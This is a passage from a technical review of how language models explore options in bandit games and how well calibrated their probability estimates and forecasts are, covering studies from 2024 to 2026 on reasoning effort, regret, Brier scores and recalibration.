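The standard bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far. It grows slowly for any option the chooser ignores, so the rule never abandons an option. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) restates a classic result that this rule's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the long run. Logarithmic growth means the rule loses roughly as much between rounds 1,000 and 10,000 as between rounds 100 and 1,000.

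Thompson sampling, another standard method, uses randomness instead of a bonus. For each option, it randomly draws an average payoff from the range that is plausible given the evidence, then picks the option with the highest draw. Options that have rarely been tried have a wide range, so they sometimes have the highest draw.

### Early models stopped looking

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit task with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. The researchers varied whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether it asked for a chain of thought, and whether it listed every past round or summarised how often each button had been tried and its average reward.

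Over 100 rounds, luck affects total payoffs too much to separate good choosers from bad ones. The researchers therefore counted the games in which the model never pressed the best button in the second half. A model that has ignored a button for 50 rounds is unlikely to go back to it.

| Chooser | Games without the best button in the second half |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought only | 50% |
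| GPT-4, summary only | 60% |
| GPT-4, hint only | 70% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and chain of thought | 30% |
| The same, with the request for a chain of thought repeated at the end | 0% |
| Greedy rule | 48% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% |

Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten games, so the differences among the failing prompts mean little. The successful prompt also worked in 40 longer games, with a failure rate of 3%. When the researchers replaced its summary with the raw list of rounds, the failure rate was 12%. No prompt worked for GPT-3.5 or Llama 2.

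A chain of thought was therefore not enough by itself. It may have been necessary, since GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning unless the prompt repeated the request. But the difference between three failures in ten games and none could be chance. The summary also helped by calculating the averages for the model. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that this kind of help may not exist in more complex problems, where a decision-maker might face each situation only a few times.

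### Calculating the right button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes of these failures in Gemma 2, a family of open conversational models from Google. They tested versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits with up to 20 buttons and 50 rounds.

With 10 buttons and a chain of thought, the 2B model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger models tried 65%. Without a chain of thought, all three tried only 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds and stayed with the best one they had found. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45%. These figures depend on the labels. When the options were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the 27B model tried almost 90% of 10 options and 60% of 20.

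Trying fewer options isn't always a mistake, because a chooser with only 50 rounds should explore less than one with 5,000. UCB tries every option once before it compares them, which takes 20 of the 50 rounds when there are 20 buttons. In that setting, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the games being short, and UCB would probably overtake the models in longer ones.

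The smallest model also tended to copy earlier choices. The researchers gave it a short random history, repeated the last choice up to 100 times, and measured which button it would press next. With many repetitions, the 2B model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, even though another button in the history had paid better. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and instead favored the button that had paid best so far. The researchers apparently read each button's probability from the model without letting it reason first, so a chain of thought might have prevented some of the copying.

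The researchers told the 27B model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's total, and press the button with the highest one. It had up to 2,048 tokens per round, enough to do all of this in writing. It calculated the right button in 87% of rounds, but in those rounds it pressed that button only 21% of the time. Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap. In 58% of the rounds with correct calculations, the model instead pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%).

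Most of the gap comes from the model's particular trouble with trying new buttons, which is narrower than a general inability to act on its reasoning. The researchers counted a choice as greedy only if it had the highest total among the buttons tried so far and a different button had the highest total overall. Once the model has tried every button, those two buttons must be the same, so every greedy error happened while at least one button was still untried. In that situation, UCB always picks an untried button. The percentage also counts the same habit repeatedly, because a model that never presses the last three buttons makes the same error every round.

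Making the models press every button once at the start of the game improved performance more than any other method the researchers tried, which supports this reading. With this change, the 27B model came close to UCB, so it could use the payoffs once it had them.

### Training models on the payoffs

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on bandits. The model wrote a chain of thought and pressed a button, and the payoff was its reward. It lost 5 points if its answer named no valid button. Good choices sometimes earned low rewards, but the better buttons gave higher rewards on average, and each round of training covered 800 choices, so much of the luck averaged out.

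Training lowered both models' regret. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried fell at first but was up 12 percentage points overall after 30,000 updates. When the history repeated a choice up to ten times, the model copied that choice 35% of the time, down from 70%. It still often copied choices that were repeated many times. Giving an extra point for each new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70% and lowered regret further.

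The same method also worked in tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the options that follow. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that moved at random, the 2B model averaged 0.15 points a game before training and 0.75 after. Against a near-perfect opponent, it went from losing almost every game to drawing.

Written reasoning was important for learning from payoffs. With answers limited to 16 tokens, the trained model barely matched the untrained one using a chain of thought. Doubling the usual 256-token limit brought the trained 2B model level with the trained 9B model.

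But a model can explore well without writing any reasoning. The researchers trained a model to imitate games played by UCB, and its regret was about the same as UCB's whether or not the training examples included UCB's calculations. In bandits this simple, a chain of thought seems to help a model discover a good strategy but isn't needed to carry it out.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning also narrowed the knowing-doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured the gap in the untrained 27B model but reported the effects of training for the smaller models.

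### People, algorithms and models

Models that explore less than UCB might still do as well as people. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on two bandit tasks that psychologists had already used in human studies.

- In the two-armed game, the average payoffs stayed fixed and each game lasted only ten rounds. The human data came from 45 people.
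- In the four-armed game, the averages drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that paid badly early on could later become the best. The human data came from 31 people.

The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 with and without a request to "think out loud". They also tested o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1, which always reasons.

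In the two-armed game, regret differed by only about one bad choice between people, models and algorithms, so there was little to improve. In the four-armed game, people had the lowest regret, and models without thinking did much worse. Thinking lowered regret substantially. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to people and did better than the standard algorithms.

The algorithms are a weak comparison in this game because they assume that averages don't change, and so rely on old payoffs for too long. When the researchers extended the two-armed game to 300 rounds, thinking improved performance there too, and models with high thinking came close to UCB. The ten-round version was probably too short to show the difference.

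Zhang and colleagues also wanted to know whether models explored deliberately or chose erratically. They fitted a formula that gives each option a score of Q + φS, plus a bonus if the chooser picked it last time. Q is the option's estimated average reward, and S is how uncertain that estimate is. The chance of choosing an option rises with its score. The chooser seeks out uncertain options if φ is positive, as UCB does, and avoids them if φ is negative.

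In the two-armed game, thinking raised φ towards the human level, and o3-mini at high effort exceeded it. Thinking usually raised φ in the four-armed game too, but the models still did almost no deliberate exploration of options they had neglected. Their lower regret there may have come from making better use of payoffs they had already seen. That would fit the button game, where Guiomar and colleagues found that reasoning improved the final answer more than the choice of button. But Zhang and colleagues don't use the fitted parameters to explain the differences in regret, and they ran each model setting only 15 times in the four-armed game.

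### Having the model carry out an algorithm

A developer can also avoid relying on the model to invent an exploration strategy. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had models carry out posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to problems where actions change the situation. They divided the work among three separately prompted models:

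- One keeps a written summary of what the evidence shows and what remains uncertain.
- One reads the summary and writes down a single plausible guess about how the world works.
- One acts as if that guess were true until the round or game ends.

The results are then added to the summary, and the process repeats. Exploration happens because the guesses vary while there is little evidence, even though none of the prompts includes an instruction to explore.

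GPT-4o running this procedure had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over 100 rounds of the same five-button bandit that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used. But this required setting the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 1.2 for the model that writes the guess. Unlike ordinary software, a language model asked for a random draw doesn't necessarily produce one. At lower temperatures, the model writing the guess often favoured the button with the most successes, which made the procedure greedy. Arumugam and Griffiths tried four temperatures with 20 runs each, so the best result may partly reflect luck.

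Their second test suggests that reasoning helps a model keep track of its beliefs. An agent in a short river can swim downstream for a certain reward of 0.005, or swim upstream for a reward of 1 at the end, though each attempt to advance succeeds only 35% of the time. GPT-4o could not keep track of its beliefs well enough to carry out the procedure. With o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the agent's regret fell to that of conventional posterior sampling.

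The same switch to o1-mini hardly helped Reflexion, an agent that writes advice to itself after each game, and an agent that only read its past games did worse. After failing to get upstream, Reflexion tended to give up and settle for the small payoff. The two models differ in more than reasoning, but the contrast suggests that a stronger model can carry out an exploration strategy without being able to come up with one.

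Results from the word-guessing game Wordle were similar. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 helped every agent, but even with DeepSeek-R1, the best of the other agents was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o. The procedure also has limits. In a longer river, even o1-mini planned badly. On a customer-service task, the procedure did much better when the researchers ensured that the initial list of possible causes included the true one.

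### Do the failures persist in 2026?

Newer models can match UCB on a small bandit problem with uninformative labels. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B with thinking, and OLMo 3.1 32B with a prompted chain of thought. The models chose among three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. On a regret scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst), Gemini scored 0.15 and Qwen 0.16 when the labels were meaningless strings of characters, compared with 0.15 for UCB. OLMo did worse, at 0.29.

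This task was much easier than the game GPT-4 had failed. The payoffs in these results had no random variation, so trying an option once revealed everything about it, and the prompt summarised the history. The researchers also didn't run the same models without reasoning, so the results don't show how much the reasoning contributed.

Meaningful labels changed the results sharply. When the worst option was labeled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", regret rose to 0.79 for Qwen and OLMo and 0.27 for Gemini. In a version about recommending clothes, misleading descriptions raised Gemini's regret to 0.56. Trusting such a label is a sensible first guess, and when the labels were accurate, it often saved the models from trying worse options. But a payoff of 25 doesn't show that the other options have lower payoffs, and trying each one once would have shown whether they did. The models explored much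 more when all the payoffs were negative, even though the differences between the options were the same, so they seem to have treated any positive payoff as good enough.

The older problem is more obvious when there are far too many options to try them all. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, on choosing batches of experiments in areas such as protein design and chemical reactions. The models saw all earlier results before each choice. The paper compared them with statistical methods that estimate each candidate's value and uncertainty, then choose using rules such as UCB.

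No setup beat the best statistical method on average, with reasoning on or off. The reasoning mentioned exploration 92% of the time, but the models mostly picked candidates close to ones they had already tested. Turning reasoning on strengthened this clustering. Stated intent to explore did not correlate with two measures of actual exploration and correlated only weakly with a third.

Akke and colleagues distinguish this from the knowing-doing gap. Gemma calculated the right button and pressed another, whereas these models chose candidates that matched the beliefs stated in their reasoning. They apparently tried to explore but were bad at identifying informative candidates. A tool that reported each candidate's uncertainty helped somewhat. Removing past results from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that the models focus too heavily on the results they are shown. The researchers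 used another language model to infer intentions from the reasoning, so the measurements of intent are approximate.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning off or at a minimum. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated proteins, and only its final pick counted. Each measurement could test a new candidate or recheck an old one. Simple scripts that did well used between 24% and 38% of their measurements on repeats. Opus used 75%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14% and often picked a candidate it had measured only once. GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to the scripts, at 44%, but all five models tested ended with a worse pick than the scripts. On one set of real protein data, Sol did slightly better than the scripts, although the difference could be due to chance.

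Opus and two older models repeated measurements so often partly because they ran out of new candidates, and most of the new ones they proposed were unusable. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition in all three. Summarising their past readings changed it by at most five percentage points, whereas GPT-4 had needed its history summarised. Like Gemma, which did better when it had to press every button once, these models did better when they were given new options. Because the three models ran with little or no reasoning, the experiment can't show whether longer reasoning would have produced better candidates. None of the three 2026 studies tested the strongest reasoning models of late 2026 on a noisy bandit.

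## Probability estimates and forecasts

Many decisions, unlike those in a bandit game, offer no second try, so the chooser needs a good probability beforehand. An insurer has to price a voyage before the ship sails, and a company has to decide whether to trust a model's answer before acting on it. Language models will state a probability for almost anything, but experiments disagree about whether reasoning makes those probabilities better. Turning reasoning on often has a large effect, good or bad. Raising the effort further has smaller and less consistent effects.

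### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and find the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The same method works for a model's confidence in its own answers, where the event is that the answer is right.

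A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has no calibration error, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring makes confident errors expensive, so a more accurate forecaster can end up with a worse score. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and each states the same confidence every time:

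| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 70% | 75% |
| Stated confidence | 70% | 97% |
| Score for a right answer | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Score for a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.941 |
| Average Brier score | 0.210 | 0.236 |

If a model is right a fraction a of the time and always states a confidence of c, its average score is a(1 − a) + (c − a)². The first term shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The second penalizes the gap between confidence and accuracy, and is zero when they are equal. Model B has the lower first term, 0.1875 compared with 0.21, but its penalty of 0.048 more than cancels that advantage.

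When a question has several possible answers, researchers often add up the squared errors for all of them. The score then runs from 0 to 2, so it isn't directly comparable with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Gains from considering other answers

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence that reasoning helps. It compared six open reasoning models with conversational models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets, two of trivia and four of harder multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model had to reason towards an answer, reason about its confidence, and then pick one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

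Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' better Brier scores. On one trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered 57% of questions correctly and its conversational counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the better Brier score, 0.251 against 0.269. The conversational models mainly erred by sounding nearly certain about almost everything. On the other trivia set, the conversational version of Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges.

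In one paper, turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B without changing its weights lowered its Brier score on a trivia set from 0.230 to 0.137. However, the paper's main tables list identical figures for Qwen3 with thinking and a different model, QwQ, on all six question sets, so one row is probably a copying mistake.

Yoon and colleagues have better evidence, from comparing each model with itself at different points in its reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought at 11 points, from start to end, and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. The reasoning models' confidence became steadily more accurate as the chain went on, while the conversational models' showed no such trend and in some cases became less accurate.

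To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the chains of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and gave the model the edited versions to answer from. These are the results on one trivia set:

| What the model had to work from | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Its full chain of thought | 49.1% | 0.241 |
| Chain without the reasoning about its own confidence | 49.4% | 0.247 |
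| Chain without hedging words such as "maybe" | 50.0% | 0.263 |
| Chain without alternatives and backtracking | 50.0% | 0.320 |
| No chain of thought | 45.7% | 0.365 |

Considering other answers was the most useful part of the reasoning. For example, a model that has written down two plausible names for an Athenian statesman has a reason to be less confident in either. Reasoning explicitly about confidence added very little.

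All three conversational models tested also became better calibrated when the researchers showed them three examples of this exploratory style. GLM-4's Brier score fell from 0.347 to 0.218. Making a reasoning model continue by adding "Wait," to the end of its chain of thought brought no reliable improvement.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting is harder than answering trivia questions, whose answers are already known, because the evidence is incomplete and keeps changing. In *FUTURESIM*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) tested models on 330 questions about events between January and March 2026, after the models' training data ended. Each model moved through the period day by day, searching an archive of the news published so far and optionally revising its forecasts. For each question, it could name up to five outcomes and give each a probability.

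The score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors. A forecast made with certainty scores 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and no forecast scores 0. One of the researchers' examples is the 2026 Super Bowl, which the Seattle Seahawks won. A forecast of 55% for the Seahawks, 25% for the Chiefs and 10% for the 49ers scores 0.725. A forecast of 55% for the Chiefs, 20% for the Bills, 15% for the Seahawks and 10% for the 49ers scores −0.075, slightly worse than no forecast, even though it includes the winning team.

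GPT-5.5 did best, although the outcome it rated most likely was right only 25% of the time. Goel and colleagues ran it at all five of its reasoning effort settings. At "none", its score was far below zero, though its accuracy suffered less. The score improved most when effort was raised from "none", and it levelled off after "high". The model also made many more tool calls at high effort than at lower settings, so some of the gain may come from finding more evidence rather than from more reasoning about it.

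Even at maximum effort, GPT-5.5 was probably overconfident. Only a quarter of its top choices were right, and 27.4% of its wrong final forecasts gave the wrong outcome a probability of at least 50%. Therefore, at most about 55% of the forecasts it made with that much confidence can have been correct.

The simulation also showed that confidence can grow without new evidence. When the researchers stopped adding news after the first day, GPT-5.5 kept revising its forecasts. The revisions mostly reinforced its earlier forecasts, and its score eventually turned negative. Several models also treated their own earlier notes as established facts, which led to confident mistakes. Zeng and Zhang's hospital models had a similar problem when they saw their own earlier risk estimates.

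Results from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, show that a model's advantage can be small. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports Brier scores of about 0.19 for four Claude models, which is 0.024 to 0.033 better than a forecast based on how often such events happen (the base rate). Newer versions did no better, and Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1.

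A model may gain more from a better method than from longer reasoning. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, observed that forecasting agents tend to collect evidence, discuss it in prose, and then state a probability without deriving it. In their method, the agent starts from a base probability, calculated from a statistical model where possible. It then looks for relevant facts that the base probability leaves out and decides how much to multiply the odds for each one.

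Suppose the base probability is 40%, so the odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. One new fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 0.8. The final odds are 0.8, which is a probability of 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44%. This calculation is Bayes' rule in odds form. It requires the facts to be separate pieces of evidence, so the agent has to merge or drop any that overlap.

On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, GPT-5.4 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.134 with the usual prose method and 0.123 with the structured method. The market price at the time of each forecast had a score of 0.149. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.103 with the prose method, 0.087 with the structured method and 0.106 for the market price. The structured method also sends the agent to primary data and has it run code, so the arithmetic of combining evidence may account for only part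 of the gain.

### Cases where more reasoning did not help

More reasoning effort can make a model more confident without making its answers much more accurate. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet across several sets of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. Higher effort improved both accuracy and calibration on average across all the sets.

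The researchers then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On these questions, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 points between low and high effort, and Claude's rose by 2. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more confident in their mistakes. This is true, but it would happen to some extent even in a perfectly calibrated model. If extra effort raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%, its confidence should rise too, even on answers that are still wrong, because it has no way to identify them. The SimpleQA result is stronger evidence of harm because it also includes right answers.

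Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to guess how confident experts were in 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The reports label many statements with a confidence level, from low to very high, and the researchers hid these labels from the models. The models also had to guess a cancer agency's ratings of how strongly the evidence links various substances and exposures to cancer.

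Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the climate labels correctly without reasoning. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a budget of 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The gain at 192 tokens was only ten statements, so it could easily be luck. On the cancer ratings, any reasoning lowered accuracy. The model also overstated the scientists' certainty more when it reasoned. On the climate statements, its average guess was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On the cancer ratings, the excess rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

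These errors could mislead a reader about the state of climate science, but they aren't errors in the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could wrongly guess that experts had "high" confidence while giving that guess a low probability of being correct. The study therefore doesn't directly contradict Yoon and colleagues.

Searching the web raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate labels to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label right after the statement it applies to, so the model may have found the labels themselves.

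In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models also gave a 95% interval for each estimate, a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Nine were reasoning models, which the researchers ran at low, medium and high reasoning effort where possible.

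The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the effort setting. Higher effort made the intervals somewhat wider but didn't significantly improve this rate, and it had no consistent effect on accuracy. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models without reasoning were about as overconfident as the rest.

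The averages across models don't show how much individual models differed. GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of budget before giving an answer on 89% of the questions. The few it did answer were probably easier, which made low effort look good. Prompt wording may also have contributed to the narrow intervals. In one published example, the prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in survey reports usually covers only sampling error. A model that guessed a percentage and attached a typical survey margin of error would look extremely overconfident.

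Hobor and colleagues also tried web search on a smaller set of questions, and it made the estimates worse overall. They had chosen statistics that don't appear word for word in published sources, so a search could turn up related numbers but rarely the right one.

### Higher accuracy with worse probabilities

The example of Models A and B closely resembles a real result. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on decisions that a business might automate, such as whether a message is phishing or whether a software patch fixes a problem. The main part of the benchmark has 78,362 questions in 87 tasks. For most open models, the researchers read the probability the model assigned to each answer label, instead of asking it to state one. They also let four of these models reason before answering, with limits of up to 2,048 tokens.

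| Qwen3.8-27B | No reasoning | Limit of 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 75.6% |
| Average confidence in the chosen answer | 81.4% | 97.4% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 11.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.391 | 0.430 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by 5.4 points and confidence by 16 points. But with a limit of 128 tokens, DiffusionGemma's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, possibly because the limit cut its reasoning short.

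The benchmark also includes models trained to return a probability for each option without writing any text. One of them, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B. It was right 73.0% of the time, with a Brier score of 0.343. Qwen3.8-27B was more accurate when it reasoned, but reasoning made its probabilities worse, while training for the task improved them.

Reasoning is also expensive. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning can't be turned off, had the highest accuracy (81.1%) and the best Brier score (0.232) at its lowest effort setting. It cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests, over 70 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, which was right 71.2% of the time without reasoning. Jev, which writes no text, reached 72.6% for about $0.05 per 1,000 requests. The Opus result shows that a reasoning model can give good probabilities, but Opus differs from the cheaper models in much more than reasoning.

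Good single decisions didn't guarantee success on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues also ran models in 127 simulated environments, including online shopping, coding and games, where each action changes what happens next. Vega, Jev and Qwen3.5-9B all chose correctly on 67.8% of individual steps taken from recorded tasks, but they succeeded on only 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of whole tasks, respectively. The best success rate was 32.9%, for Gemma-4-31B without reasoning. The researchers didn't report results on these tasks for Opus 5.5 or the other most accurate models, so we can't tell from these figures whether strong reasoning helps there.

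### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in their questions, in how they varied the reasoning, and in where the probabilities came from. Any of these differences could explain why some found that reasoning helped and others that it hurt.

| Study | Task | Change in reasoning | Source of the probability | Effect on the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Trivia and exam questions | Conversational to reasoning model | Stated | Better |
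| Goel and colleagues | News forecasts | None to maximum | Stated | Much better, then level |
| Mei and colleagues | Graduate science | Low to high effort | Stated | Better |
| Mei and colleagues | Recall of facts | Low to high effort | Stated | Worse |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Guessing experts' confidence | None to a few hundred tokens | Choice of label | Worse |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | Low to high effort | Stated interval | No consistent change |
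| Chen and colleagues | Mixed decisions | None to 2,048 tokens | Answer tokens | Worse for Qwen3.8-27B |

Reasoning might help when a model has to infer an answer and hurt when it only has to recall one. A model can work through a physics problem, but it can't derive a date it never learned, and trying may make it more confident in a guess. The contrast between GPQA and SimpleQA fits this account, as does the finding by Filbry and colleagues that reasoning produced almost perfect probabilities when the prompt contained all the evidence. But Yoon and colleagues found clear gains on trivia. Their models had learned many of the answers, and considering alternatives may have helped them detect when their recall was weak. The effect of reasoning may depend on whether it produces anything relevant to the answer, including a plausible alternative.

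The amount of reasoning explains the size of the effects better than their direction. Going from no reasoning to some greatly improved GPT-5.5's forecasts but worsened Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities and Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses about experts. Further reasoning mostly had smaller or mixed effects. GPT-5.5's forecasts levelled off, adding "Wait," brought no reliable gain, and moving from low to high effort made no consistent difference to the intervals. Even a first chain of thought didn't help Yoon and colleagues' conversational models, because the models rarely used it to question their answers.

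The best explanation for the System1-Arena result is where the probability comes from. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied open models that answer questions about images. Such a model has usually stated its conclusion in its chain of thought before it writes its final answer. This makes the answer token easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right, so the token's probability mostly measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning before it.

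In principle, a model's overall probability of answering B is an average over all the chains it might have written, weighted by how likely it was to write each one. A single chain shows only one part of that average. Suppose a model would conclude B in seven chains out of ten and C in the other three, and that after each chain it assigns 97% to its conclusion. A reader of one answer will see 97% for either B or C, although sampling ten answers and counting them would give about 70% for B.

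Welch and colleagues found that reasoning usually raised accuracy but made answer-token probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained a reliable guide to correctness and often became a better one. Longer reasoning chains went with lower confidence on average, so chain length did not cause the decline in answer-token probabilities' usefulness. The main tests measured how well confidence ranks answers rather than calibration, and models that read only text might behave differently.

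The SimpleQA result suggests that stated probabilities can have the same problem. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that arguments become more self-consistent as they get longer, and that this consistency raises models' confidence even though it isn't evidence. Training may add to the problem. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only right answers made a small model's stated confidence less reliable on unfamiliar questions.

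Together, the results favour asking a reasoning model to consider rival answers and then state a probability. They give little reason to use the highest effort setting just to get better probabilities. This conclusion is tentative because none of these studies varied the task, the amount of reasoning and the source of the probability together. Most of the models were also older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Chen and colleagues did test Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only at their lowest effort settings.

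### What overconfidence costs

A model's overconfidence does harm when someone uses its probability to decide whether to accept its most likely answer or do something else, such as pay for a second opinion. Someone who always accepts that answer is unaffected, because only accuracy matters to them.

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $100, and a human reviewer who catches every error costs $10. The company should pay for a review whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. For simplicity, suppose also that Qwen3.8-27B's confidence in every answer equals its average confidence. Without reasoning, that average is 81.4%, which implies an 18.6% chance of error, so the company pays $10 per decision for a review. With reasoning, the average is 97.4%, so the company skips the review. But the model is wrong 24.4% of the time with reasoning, so errors cost the company an average of $24.40 per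 decision. That is $14.40 more than it spends without reasoning, even though reasoning makes the model more accurate.

If a review cost $30, the company would correctly skip it in both cases. Reasoning would then save $5.40 per decision by being more accurate. Overconfidence is therefore most expensive when the true chance of an error is high enough to justify caution but the stated chance is not.

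### What recalibration can repair

The simplest fix is to adjust a model's stated probabilities to match its past accuracy. If a model has been right 75% of the time when it said 97%, a user can read its next "97%" as 75%. For Model B, this lowers the Brier score from 0.236 to 0.1875, which is better than Model A's 0.21. With the adjusted probability, the company in the example would again choose to pay for the review.

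Hobor and colleagues used a related method, conformal prediction, to correct the model's intervals. They set aside 30% of the questions, measured how far each estimate was from the known answer, and divided that error by the width of the model's interval. If a model estimated 40% with an interval from 38% to 42%, and the truth was 50%, the 10-point error was 2.5 times the 4-point width. They then found the multiple that covered about 95% of these errors and used it to set the intervals for the remaining questions. With a multiple of 3, the interval from 38% to 42% becomes 28% to 52%.

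The corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in most cases. The multiples were typically between 2 and 5, which Hobor and colleagues describe as making the intervals two to five times as wide. By their formula, the intervals become four to ten times as wide, because the original interval extends only half its width on either side. Intervals that wide reflect the uncertainty better but may be too vague to settle a decision.

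This recalibration requires questions with known answers. The researchers' rule of thumb is at least 15 for each combination of model and subject. It works only if new questions resemble the old ones. A hospital could recalibrate a model on last year's patients, but it would have to recalibrate again if it changed the model or began treating a different group of patients.

Recalibration also can't separate answers to which the model gave nearly the same probability. Gemma-4-31B assigned its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of the System1-Arena questions. Correcting those probabilities would lower nearly all of them by similar amounts, so the user still wouldn't know which answers to check. Sampling several answers to each question and measuring how often they agree can provide that information, but generating ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating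 one.

Mei and colleagues gave a model's chain of thought to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before estimating the chance that the answer was right. This improved the calibration of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Developers can also train models directly to give better probabilities. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method in which the model states its confidence twice. Before reasoning, it estimates how likely it is to solve the question, and training compares this estimate with the model's results over a group of attempts. After reasoning, it estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the reasoning changed the model's confidence.

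## Acting on beliefs and stakes

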